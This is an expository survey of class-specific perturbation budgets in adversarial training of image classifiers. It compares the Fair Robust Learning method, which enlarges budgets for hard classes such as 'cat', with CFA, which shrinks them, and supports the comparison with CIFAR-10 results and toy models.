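# Class-specific perturbation budgets in adversarial training

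## How adversarial training sets a perturbation budget, and why classes end up unequal

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool. During training, a simulated attacker alters each image slightly so that the classifier tends to get it wrong, and the classifier then learns from the altered image and its correct label. The perturbation budget, usually written ε and also called the radius or margin, limits how much the attacker can change an image. Standard adversarial training uses the same budget for every image, and the resulting models resist attack much better on some classes than on others. Since 2021, several research groups have tried to narrow that gap by giving each class its own budget, but they disagree about whether the badly protected classes need a larger budget or a smaller one.

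### The attacker's limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so little that a person would still name it correctly, but a classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget limits the size of that change. Most work on class-specific budgets uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs divided equally among ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by the largest change to any single number. The budget is divided by 255 because the software rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, the attacker may raise or lower any or all of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128.

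With the budget fixed, training becomes two optimizations, one nested inside the other:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker searches for the image within the budget with the highest loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attacker finds.

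Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
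4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, clip it back to ε.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, one round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$, where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the clipping. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the common settings of a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten rounds. Without clipping, ten steps could change a pixel by 20/255, well over the budget. PGD training minimizes the loss on these attacked images alone.

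The main alternative, TRADES, keeps the clean image in the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it for two classes, and the version now in general use reads

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

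KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities lies from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any change in the prediction under attack, and since the label $y$ does not appear in it, it does so even where the clean prediction was wrong to begin with. The regularization strength β sets the exchange rate between the two, and 6 is the usual value. (Zhang and colleagues write a constant 1/λ where later papers write β.)

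### Three kinds of error

TRADES rests on a piece of bookkeeping that the whole debate about budgets uses. An image counts towards the *clean error* if the classifier gets it wrong with no attack at all. It counts towards the *boundary error* if the classifier gets it right when clean but some change within the budget makes it wrong, which means that the image lies too close to a decision boundary, the border between the regions where the classifier gives different answers. The *robust error* covers every image that is wrong under attack for either reason, so

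$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The identity holds for a whole test set and for each class separately. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are 100% minus the corresponding errors.

A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows the tension between clean error and boundary error. A line is divided into strips of width ε, labeled alternately negative and positive. A classifier that follows the strips has no clean error, but its boundary error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, and its robust error of 50% is the lowest possible. However, its robust accuracy is 100% on the positive class and 0% on the negative class, and an average over all images does not penalize that difference.

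Real networks show the same trade-off in a milder form. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at regularization strengths of 1 and 6. Raising the strength from 1 to 6 reduced the average boundary error from 43.1% to 29.9% but increased the average clean error from 14.6% to 19.6%. For the worst class on each measure, clean error rose by 7.9 points, more than the average of 5.0, and robust error fell by 7.1 points, less than the average of 8.4.

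### Training budget and test budget

So far, ε has been the training budget. Researchers measure robust accuracy by attacking the trained model on images it did not train on, and that attack has its own budget. The two budgets are separate choices, though they often have the same value. Suppose researchers train a model with a budget of 4/255 for cats and 10/255 for automobiles, then test both classes at 8/255. The model trained on cats whose pixels moved by at most 4 levels, but the test can move them by up to 8. Experiments are needed to find out whether cats lose protection as a result, because the loss formula does not determine this.

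Researchers often vary the training budget while keeping the test budget fixed. In *CFA* (Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training), Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight CIFAR-10 models with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them all at 8/255. Ahn, in *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, ran a similar experiment with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Average clean accuracy fell steadily as the training budget grew. Average robust accuracy rose until the training budget reached the test budget of 8/255, then gained little under PGD training and declined under TRADES. Results differed widely between classes, however. The class "chair" kept nearly all of its clean accuracy even at 16/255, and its robust accuracy improved up to a budget of about 6/255. The class "fox" lost much of its clean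 accuracy and stayed below 5% robust accuracy at every training budget Ahn tried.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. PGD-20 runs the PGD procedure above for twenty rounds against the trained model. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Adaptive auto attack came later and is faster. It chooses its starting points from directions that worked on earlier images and stops attacking images that seem too hard to break.

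Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit, because a failed attack does not prove that no damaging change exists. The choice of attack can matter more for the weakest class than for the average. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered a PGD-trained network's average robust accuracy by 2.9 points (49.3% to 46.4%) and its worst-class robust accuracy by 4.2 points (21.0% to 16.8%). A gain of a few points for a hard class under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that the class has become more robust.

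### The gap between classes

The best-known figures on this problem come from Xu and colleagues. Their PGD-trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, had 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy on "automobile", but 65% and 17% on "cat". They attacked it with twenty rounds of PGD at a test budget of 8/255. Their full results for all ten classes differ from these figures by about a point. In the table, boundary error is robust error minus clean error, and "ordinary training" means training on clean images only.

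| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, PGD training | Boundary error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 53.9% | 74.7% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 45.1% | 68.4% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 39.5% | 66.4% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 37.2% | 47.0% |
| Airplane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 33.2% | 44.9% |
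| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 32.8% | 42.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 34.4% | 40.8% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 28.2% | 34.3% |

Ordinary training leaves all ten classes with a robust error of 100%. Adversarial training lowers that error for every class, by 65.7 points for automobiles but only 17.3 for cats. It also raises clean error more for cats, by 23.5 points compared with 4.3 for automobiles.

Cats have 48.4 points more robust error than automobiles. Of that gap, 28.7 points come from clean error, the mistakes the network makes without an attack, and 19.7 come from boundary error, the correct predictions that the attack overturns. A rule that restores clean accuracy on cats could therefore raise their robust accuracy without making any individual prediction more stable, provided that enough of the recovered images survive the attack. Boundary error also understates how fragile cats are,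 because a class with many clean mistakes has fewer correct predictions for the attack to overturn. The attack overturns about 73% of correct predictions on cats and 30% of those on automobiles.

In this debate, a "hard class" is one with low accuracy *under adversarial training*, and difficulty under ordinary training predicts that only roughly. For example, with ordinary training, the clean error for deer is close to that for horses (6.1% against 5.2%). But after PGD training, the robust error for deer is 28 points higher than for horses, and deer have the largest boundary error of all ten classes.

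When Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement on a larger network, WideResNet-28, robust error fell to 77.2% for cats and 29.3% for automobiles, but the gap between them barely changed. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, robust accuracy ranged from 61% for the digit 1 to 26% for the digit 8.

The gap between classes under plain PGD training has changed little since 2021. In 2025, Zhi and colleagues measured a ResNet-18 under PGD-20 and found 71.9% robust accuracy on "ship" and 21.2% on "cat", a gap of just over 50 points. Under AutoAttack, their PGD-trained network averaged 47.0%, with 18.8% for its worst class. Zhao and colleagues report 46.4% and 16.8% for the same kind of training. The two-point difference in worst-class accuracy is about what noise would produce, since CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class and sampling alone gives a standard error of a little over one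 point at this level. Zhao and colleagues also found TRADES somewhat more even, at 48.2% on average and 25.9% for the worst class. Their network with ordinary training had 86.3% clean accuracy on its worst class, so a class with high clean accuracy can still have low robust accuracy after adversarial training.

The weakest class is also fairly stable across models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 publicly available robust models for CIFAR-10 from a range of training methods. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of them and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" was the strongest in ten. The paper scored classes using a certified lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter a prediction, and the models were built for a different norm (ℓ2, which adds up the squared changes over all pixels). The scores are therefore not comparable with the accuracies above,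 but the class ranking is similar.

To explain why classes end up unequal, Zhi and colleagues point out that cats lie close to dogs, birds and deer in a network's internal representation. Xu and colleagues show in a simplified two-class model that minimizing the average robust error moves the decision boundary towards the more spread-out class, which increases that class's error.

### A loss with separate settings for each class

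If a shared setting produces unequal results, an obvious response is to stop sharing it. TRADES has a budget and a regularization strength, and any loss can carry a weight that says how much each example counts. Making all three depend on the label gives

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; w_y \Big[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta_y \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_y} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

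Setting $\varepsilon_y = 8/255$, $\beta_y = 6$ and $w_y = 1$ for every class recovers ordinary TRADES. PGD training replaces the bracketed term with the loss on the attacked image, $\max L(f_\theta(x'), y)$ within the budget $\varepsilon_y$, so only the budget and the weight are left to choose.

The loss weight $w_y$ changes how much errors on a class count, without changing the attack. The budget $\varepsilon_y$ changes the training images. The regularization strength $\beta_y$ shifts the balance within a class between accuracy on clean images and stability under attack. These settings can also interfere with one another, because lowering $\beta_y$ reduces a class's total share of the loss as well as its stability penalty, unless the weight compensates. The loss of Wei and colleagues compensates by dividing the bracket by $1 + \beta_y$, which is equivalent to setting $w_y = 1/(1+\beta_y)$.

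All three settings apply only during training, when the label is known. The finished model receives an image without a label, and the standard test attacks every class with the same budget.

Class-specific methods are mostly rules for choosing these numbers, often updated every epoch (one pass through the training images) based on how well the model does on each class. The rules set the budget in opposite ways. Xu and colleagues' Fair Robust Learning (FRL) enlarges $\varepsilon_y$ for classes with a high boundary error. CFA gives hard classes a smaller $\varepsilon_y$ and a smaller $\beta_y$. Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial Training (DAFA), from 2024, moves budget and loss weight to hard classes from the classes that the model confuses them with. For "cat", FRL would normally set a budget above 8/255 and CFA would set one below it, and the papers on both methods report better protection for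 the worst class.

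## The case for larger budgets for hard classes

FRL was proposed in the paper that Shah and colleagues credit with formalizing the problem of unequal robustness. In it, Xu and colleagues argued that if attacks at 8/255 overturn too many of a class's correct predictions, the network should train against stronger attacks on that class. Earlier work had found that training above the test budget can make a network more robust at that budget, and FRL does this only for the classes that need it.

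### Equal errors, within a tolerance

Ideally, Xu and colleagues want a model to have the same clean error in every class and the same robust error in every class. FRL relaxes this. It minimizes the average robust error subject to two limits on every class $i$:

$$\min_f \; R_{\text{rob}}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} R_{\text{clean}}(f,i) - R_{\text{clean}}(f) \le \tau_1 \\ R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i) - R_{\text{bndy}}(f) \le \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

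$R(f,i)$ is the error on class $i$, and $R(f)$ is the average error over all classes. The tolerances $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ limit how far a class's error can exceed the average, but it can be below the average by any amount. Xu and colleagues tried tolerances of 5 and 7 percentage points.

The second limit is on boundary error because penalizing a class's robust error would also penalize its clean error, and the two may need different treatment. For example, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Xu and colleagues has an average clean error of 16.2% and an average boundary error of 39.1% over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With a tolerance of 5 points, cats and birds exceed both limits, dogs exceed only the clean error limit, and deer exceed only the boundary error limit.

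### The training loop and the budget update

FRL fine-tunes a network that has already been through adversarial training:

1. Set aside 300 training images per class for validation.
2. Measure each class's clean error and boundary error on those images, with the attack at the test budget of 8/255.
3. Raise the weight on clean loss for classes that break the clean-error limit.
4. For classes with too much boundary error, raise the weight on boundary loss (Xu and colleagues call this "Reweight"), enlarge the budget ("Remargin"), or do both.
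5. Train with the new settings, then go back to step 2.

The weights are Lagrange multipliers, which penalize violations of a limit. Each round adds $\alpha\,(R(f,i) - R(f) - \tau)$ to a class's multiplier, so the multiplier keeps growing while the class is over the limit. The update rate α is 0.05 for the first 40 epochs and shrinks tenfold every 40 epochs after that.

The budget has a multiplicative update:

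$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow \varepsilon_i \cdot \exp\big(\alpha\,(R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i) - \tau_2)\big)$$

Suppose a class starts with a budget of 8/255 and a boundary error of 55.9%, the worst-class figure for PGD training in the paper's main results. With α = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.05, the exponent is 0.05 × (0.559 − 0.05) ≈ 0.025, and the budget grows by about 2.6%, to 8.2/255. If the boundary error stayed the same, the budget would double to 16/255 after about 28 updates. Xu and colleagues cap it there because very large budgets reduce clean accuracy.

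Read literally, this formula enlarges all ten budgets, though at different speeds. The multiplier update compares a class with the average, as the limits require, but the printed budget update compares it only with τ, and every class in the PGD-trained network has a boundary error far above 5%. Even automobiles, the best-protected class, have an error of 28.2%. If that error stayed constant, their budget would grow to about 12.7/255 in 40 updates.

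Subtracting the average as well would give very different budgets. Only cats, birds and deer would then get larger ones. After 40 updates at constant error, the deer budget would rise to about 9.7/255, while the automobile budget would fall to about 5.8/255. Zhao and colleagues use a relative rule like this when they add class-specific budgets to their own method. They say it follows FRL, increasing the budget for hard classes and slightly reducing it for easy ones. Xu and colleagues also write that their method raises the budget "for some classes", which fits the relative version better than the printed one. The code they shared through a Google Drive link would show which version they ran.

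The difference matters because raising every class's budget is not a promising way to even out accuracy across classes. Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, found that larger shared budgets made robustness vary more between classes, according to the summary by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*. Ahn also found that the spread between classes in both clean and robust accuracy grew with the budget on CIFAR-100. So if FRL's budgets help, it is probably because they differ between classes.

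### Why a larger budget and not just a larger weight

Raising a loss weight is simpler than changing the attack. To justify FRL's use of both, Xu and colleagues present an experiment on the class "deer". In one series of CIFAR-10 networks, they raised the weight on deer's boundary error in steps, up to 4.5 times the weight of the other classes. In another, they raised deer's budget up to 2.5 times the original, to 20/255, which is above FRL's own cap. All other classes kept their usual settings.

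The larger weight reduced boundary error for the deer class but increased its clean error. The larger budget reduced the class's boundary error and robust error without increasing its clean error. Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger weight only replaces one kind of error with another within the class, while a larger budget can improve the class relative to the others.

The result for weights arises because a deer image that the network classifies as a horse both before and after the attack has no boundary error. A network penalized heavily for unstable predictions on deer can therefore reduce its boundary error partly by misclassifying deer more consistently.

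The two-class model in the same paper suggests one way a larger budget could avoid this drawback. Its illustration uses two clouds of points in a plane, a hard class centred at (2, 2) with variance 2 and an easy class centred at (−2, −2) with variance 1. The attacker can move each coordinate by 0.5. The straight boundary with the lowest average robust error gives a robust error of 4.7% on the hard class and 3.1% on the easy class.

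If we raise the training budget of the hard class alone to 0.75 and still test both classes at 0.5, the best boundary moves towards the easy class, because the attacker in training pushes the hard class's points further that way. The hard class's robust error falls to 3.8% and the easy class's rises to 4.1%. Clean error on the hard class also falls, from 1.5% to 1.2%, much as in the deer experiment. Average robust error rises slightly, from 3.9% to 4.0%. In this model, the hard class gains only because the boundary moves towards the easy class.

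Xu and colleagues plot only the errors of deer, so the deer experiment can't show whether something similar happened to the classes around them in the real networks. Deer may also be an unusually good candidate for a larger budget. Their clean error is within the 5-point tolerance, so attacks are their main problem. Harder training images could do much more harm to cats, which the network often gets wrong even without an attack.

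Some support for the general intuition comes from ordinary training, without an attacker. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) derives a bound on each class's error that depends on how much the class's features vary, and uses it to argue for larger margins for hard classes. However, these margins apply to the network's output scores and internal representations, while a perturbation budget limits changes to the input. The bound therefore can't be used to decide how far an attacker should be allowed to change a pixel.

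### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Xu and colleagues tested FRL with PGD attacks at 8/255. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-18, with both tolerances at 5 points. The worst class can differ between columns, so a row's worst clean and worst boundary errors do not add up to its worst robust error.

| Training | CIFAR-10 worst clean | CIFAR-10 worst boundary | CIFAR-10 worst robust | CIFAR-10 average robust | SVHN worst robust | SVHN average robust |
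|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 33.8% | 55.9% | 82.7% | 56.4% | 73.7% | 46.4% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 39.1% | 49.5% | 77.6% | 49.3% | 76.6% | 43.1% |
| FRL, weights | 22.5% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 57.6% | 69.7% | 46.1% |
| FRL, budgets | 24.9% | 50.6% | 75.5% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 48.9% |
| FRL, weights and budgets | 26.8% | 44.5% | 69.5% | 52.7% | 64.0% | 43.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the budget version of FRL lowers the worst-class robust error from 82.7% to 75.5%, and the combination lowers it to 69.5%. The combination is also the best of the five on SVHN.

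Not all of this should be credited to budgets. On CIFAR-10, weights alone did slightly better for the worst class than the budget version (73.3% error against 75.5%). The budget version also probably doesn't isolate the effect of budgets, because from the description it appears to replace only the weight on boundary loss and keep the extra weight on clean loss. That would explain why its worst-class clean error fell by 8.9 points and its worst-class boundary error by only 5.3.

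Xu and colleagues also compared FRL with weights alone to FRL with weights and larger budgets, which seems to measure the effect of budgets more directly than the deer experiment does. They ran both versions on two datasets, with two networks and two tolerances, making eight pairs. Adding larger budgets reduced the worst-class robust error in all eight, by between 2.9 and 9.7 points. The largest reduction, from 76.8% to 67.1%, came on CIFAR-10 with the bigger WideResNet-28. The tables give one number per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the size of any one reduction is uncertain, but reductions in all eight pairs are unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence for larger budgets.

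FRL did not equalize error across classes as intended. With both class weights and class-specific budgets, and a tolerance of 5 points, the worst class on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the average by 9.8 points in clean error and 8.8 points in boundary error. With PGD training, the gaps were 18.3 and 15.0 points.

### The cost to the average

The main objection to FRL is that it protects the worst class while harming the others. In the table, TRADES at a regularization strength of 6 has a lower average robust error on CIFAR-10 than any version of FRL, which suggests such a trade-off. Wei and colleagues pursued this objection in 2023 using AutoAttack. They trained each method five times and kept the checkpoint with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy. They also tried weight averaging, which replaces the network's parameters with a running average over training. Zhao and colleagues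 later ran similar comparisons, including one on MobileNet-v2, a network small enough for phones.

These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the average over all classes first and the worst class second:

| Rerun | PGD training | TRADES | FRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 46.7% / 20.1% | 48.3% / 21.7% | 45.9% / 25.4% |
| The same, with weight averaging | 49.6% / 21.3% | 49.7% / 24.2% | 46.1% / 25.6% |
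| Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 46.4% / 16.8% | 48.2% / 25.9% | 46.5% / 28.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, MobileNet-v2 | 44.4% / 18.5% | 46.3% / 22.1% | 43.5% / 28.4% |

In the first row, FRL gains 3.7 points over TRADES for the worst class but loses 2.4 points on average. This means about 37 fewer test images fail in the worst class, but about 240 more fail overall. Weight averaging adds 2.5 points to the worst class under TRADES but only 0.2 under FRL, which cuts FRL's advantage there to 1.4 points and widens its average deficit to 3.6. Wei and colleagues also argue that larger budgets mainly reduce overfitting, and that needing an already robust network to start from adds computation.

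Part of this increase in average robust error is unavoidable, because FRL minimizes that error under extra constraints, and adding constraints to a minimization can never lower the minimum. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the attacker. Someone who attacks images at random does better against FRL than against TRADES, but an attacker who can choose the class will target the weakest one. Xu and colleagues illustrate the second case with a traffic-sign recognizer that is reliable overall but easy to fool on a few signs.

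The comparison also depends on the baseline. Against PGD training, FRL's average accuracy is 0.8 points lower in the first row of the table and 0.1 points higher in the third, while its worst-class accuracy is 5.3 and 11.3 points higher. Wei and colleagues prefer TRADES as the baseline because FRL uses the TRADES loss, and that seems fairer. Against TRADES, FRL is still ahead on the worst class in all four rows, by 6.3 points on MobileNet-v2.

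It is also unclear whether the larger budgets cause the drop in average robustness. In the eight pairs from Xu and colleagues, adding budgets to weights reduced the average robust error six times, left it unchanged once and raised it by 0.1 points once. It usually also raised clean error, by up to one point. Those figures come from PGD attacks, and neither AutoAttack rerun separates the effect of the budgets from that of the weights. If the same pattern holds under AutoAttack, the objection applies more to FRL's loss weights than to its budgets, and so also to the alternative of using weights alone.

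A more serious worry is that FRL's gains shrink or vanish in harder settings. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes, because single classes are very small. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained with FRL reached 2.8% on these classes, compared with 3.2% for TRADES, and its average was also lower (21.1% against 23.6%). Ahn's CIFAR-100 experiment with the smaller ResNet-9 gave similar results under PGD. FRL reduced average robust accuracy from 19.6% to 15.9% and raised the worst class from 0% to 1%, a difference of one test image. The spread between classes narrowed, but the best class fell from 67% to 59%.

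Hardy (2022), in *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, tried to reproduce FRL with a much smaller network and dataset and about ten GPU hours of compute. Raising the loss weights of poorly performing classes worked as Xu and colleagues had found. Larger perturbation budgets narrowed the differences between classes but somewhat reduced performance, and they did not make the weakest classes more robust. Hardy could do little tuning, so this is weak evidence against larger budgets in general. It suggests that a narrower gap alone is a poor sign of success, since the gap also narrows when the stronger classes get worse.

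## The case for smaller budgets for hard classes

Larger budgets did not help the weakest classes in Hardy's small experiment. Wei and colleagues argue that they can harm such classes, because strong training attacks add little to a hard class's robustness and greatly reduce its clean accuracy. They support this with a two-class model and two series of CIFAR-10 networks. Their method, CFA, therefore reduces both the budget and the stability penalty for hard classes.

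### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

In the model, each input has a label $y$, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and $d+1$ features. The first feature is reliable: it is always +1 or −1, it matches the label with probability $p_y$, and a small perturbation cannot flip its sign. The other $d$ features are fragile. Each is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where η is below 1/2, so each is only weakly correlated with the label. Many fragile features together are informative, but an attacker who can shift each of them by η can remove that information.

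The two classes differ only in how often the reliable feature is right. It is right more often for class +1, which makes −1 the hard class. The classifier is

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \dots + x_{d+1}}{w}\Big)$$

Training can adjust only $w$, the weight on the reliable feature relative to each fragile one. With a large $w$, the classifier almost ignores the fragile features.

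Wei and colleagues prove four theorems about this classifier:

1. At every $w$, the hard class has lower clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than the easy class.
2. As the training budget grows from 0 to η, the $w$ with the best overall robust accuracy grows too. A larger $w$ can therefore stand in for a stronger training attack.
3. The $w$ that gives the best clean accuracy is smaller for the hard class than for the easy one.
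4. Beyond the easy class's best $w$, any further increase costs both classes clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more. An increase in $w$ also raises the robust accuracy of both classes, and the hard class gains less.

The third theorem is easy to check with a single fragile feature. If the reliable feature is right, the classifier answers correctly with probability $\Phi(w+\eta)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the reliable feature is wrong, the fragile one has to outvote it, which happens with probability $\Phi(\eta-w)$. Clean accuracy is therefore

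$$A_y(w) = p_y\,\Phi(w+\eta) + (1-p_y)\,\Phi(\eta-w)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_y/(1-p_y) = e^{2\eta w}$, so the best weight for clean accuracy is

$$w_y^* = \frac{\ln\big(p_y/(1-p_y)\big)}{2\eta}$$

The same formula holds for any number of fragile features. If η = 0.4 and the reliable feature is right 70% of the time for the hard class and 85% for the easy class, the best weights are about 1.06 and 2.17, respectively. The hard class peaks at a lower weight because its reliable feature is wrong more often, and only the fragile features can correct those errors.

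The table continues this example. The test attack shifts the fragile feature by 0.4, exactly enough to cancel its lean.

| Weight $w$ | Hard class, clean accuracy | Hard class, robust accuracy | Easy class, clean accuracy | Easy class, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 63.7% | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 69.1% | 85.1% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 69.9% | 85.0% | 84.9% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 improves the easy class's clean accuracy by 2.9 points and its robust accuracy by 9.5 points. The hard class gains 5.4 points of robust accuracy but loses 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

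### How far the model supports smaller budgets

The table also poses a problem for the argument, because the hard class is most robust at the largest weight. By the fourth theorem, a stronger training attack therefore still helps the hard class, though less than it helps the easy class. If the only goal were robust accuracy on the hard class, the attack should stay strong. The theorems give a reason to weaken it for the sake of clean accuracy, but the claim that a smaller budget makes a hard class more robust needs experimental support.

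One qualification in CFA's favour is that the fourth theorem's result on robust accuracy requires a test attack strong enough to cancel the fragile features' lean. If the attacker can shift them only by a smaller amount $e$ (and cannot touch the reliable feature), the best weight for a class's robust accuracy is $\ln(p_y/(1-p_y))$ divided by $2(\eta-e)$. With $e = 0.2$, the hard class's robust accuracy peaks at a weight of about 2.1, and a stronger training attack would then lower its robust accuracy as well. But here, raising the weight from 2 to 3 lowers the hard class's robust accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

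The theorems also vary a single attack strength shared by both classes, whereas CFA changes each class's budget separately. The same algebra can handle separate budgets. If both classes train at a budget of 0.2, the best weight is about 3.1. Cutting only the hard class's budget to 0.1 lowers the weight to about 2.4. The hard class's clean accuracy then rises from 70.1% to 70.5%, while its robust accuracy falls by 0.3 points against a shift of 0.4 and rises by less than 0.1 points against a shift of 0.2. So even in the model built to motivate CFA, a smaller budget for the hard class mostly improves clean accuracy, and whether it helps or hurts robustness depends on the test attack.

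A probably more important limitation is that the classifier has no constant term, so its boundary always passes through the origin and cannot move to give one class more room. In the Gaussian model of Xu and colleagues, a larger budget helped the hard class only because the boundary could move. In *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023) proved for the same kind of Gaussian data that enlarging only the hard class's budget lowers its clean and robust errors and raises those of the easy class, provided the classes' spreads are not too different.

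Ma and colleagues also let the boundary move, but they enlarge both classes' budgets together. In their Gaussian model, the more vulnerable class then loses robustness outright, a stronger result than the fourth theorem. The two Gaussian results are compatible because one involves changing a single class's budget and the other involves changing both. Still, a toy model can support either rule, depending on what its classifier can adjust and which budgets change.

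### Training at eight budgets

The experiments provide more of the evidence for smaller budgets. Wei and colleagues tested their eight PGD-trained networks, with training budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, against ten rounds of PGD at 8/255. Training lasted 200 epochs, with the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) cut tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. They averaged each class's robust accuracy separately over epochs 101 to 120, when the networks are most robust, and epochs 181 to 200, the end of training.

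The two stretches of training differ because of robust overfitting. After the first cut in the learning rate, a network keeps getting better on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. In Wei and colleagues' main results, the average robust accuracy of a PGD-trained network falls from 46.7% at its best checkpoint (a copy saved during training) to 43.0% at its last.

Around the peak, the easy classes became more robust with every increase in the training budget, up to 16/255, but three hard classes (bird, cat and deer) became less robust once the budget went above 8/255. At the end of training, robust accuracy rose with the budget in every class. Averaged across classes, budgets above 8/255 gave a clear advantage at the end of training but no significant improvement at the peak.

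This is why Wei and colleagues say that FRL's larger budgets mainly reduce overfitting. Stopping early gives a better network overall, so they set out to improve the worst class at that point in training, where large budgets hurt the hard classes. This is a reasonable case against *enlarging* those classes' budgets. It is a weaker case for shrinking them below 8/255, because the decline begins only above that value and every class in a run had the same budget.

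Ma and colleagues ran a separate sweep that appears to go further. They trained ResNet-50 networks with PGD at four budgets and attacked them at 16/255 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. Robust accuracy on four of the CIFAR-10 classes, and on average, was:

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
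| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

The cat and deer classes do best with the smallest training budget, even though none of the training budgets exceeds the test budget. Ma and colleagues interpret this as adversarial training "sacrificing" the vulnerable classes to improve the average.

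However, a single-step attack is weak, and it makes networks trained at small budgets look more robust than they are. When Ma and colleagues attacked the same networks with twenty steps of PGD, the one trained at 4/255 averaged only 3.3% accuracy, while the one trained at 16/255 averaged 23.9%. A stronger attack would therefore probably eliminate most of the 12.0% accuracy for cats at the smallest budget, and the downward trend could disappear or reverse. The gains for ships are much too large for the weakness of the attack to explain, so the sweep is better evidence that easy classes benefit from large budgets than that hard classes benefit from small ones.

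### Varying the regularization strength

Wei and colleagues also varied the stability penalty, training TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 with β from 1 to 8 and averaging results over epochs 151 to 170, where TRADES performs best. A larger β improved robust accuracy on easy classes with little loss of clean accuracy, but on bird, cat and deer it greatly reduced clean accuracy and improved robust accuracy only slightly.

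This closely matches the fourth theorem and has the same limitation. The hard classes still gained some robustness from a larger β, so lowering it for cats seems to give up a little robust accuracy for a larger gain in clean accuracy. That may well be worthwhile, but it differs from the claim about budgets, where the hard classes' robust accuracy did fall at the peak of training.

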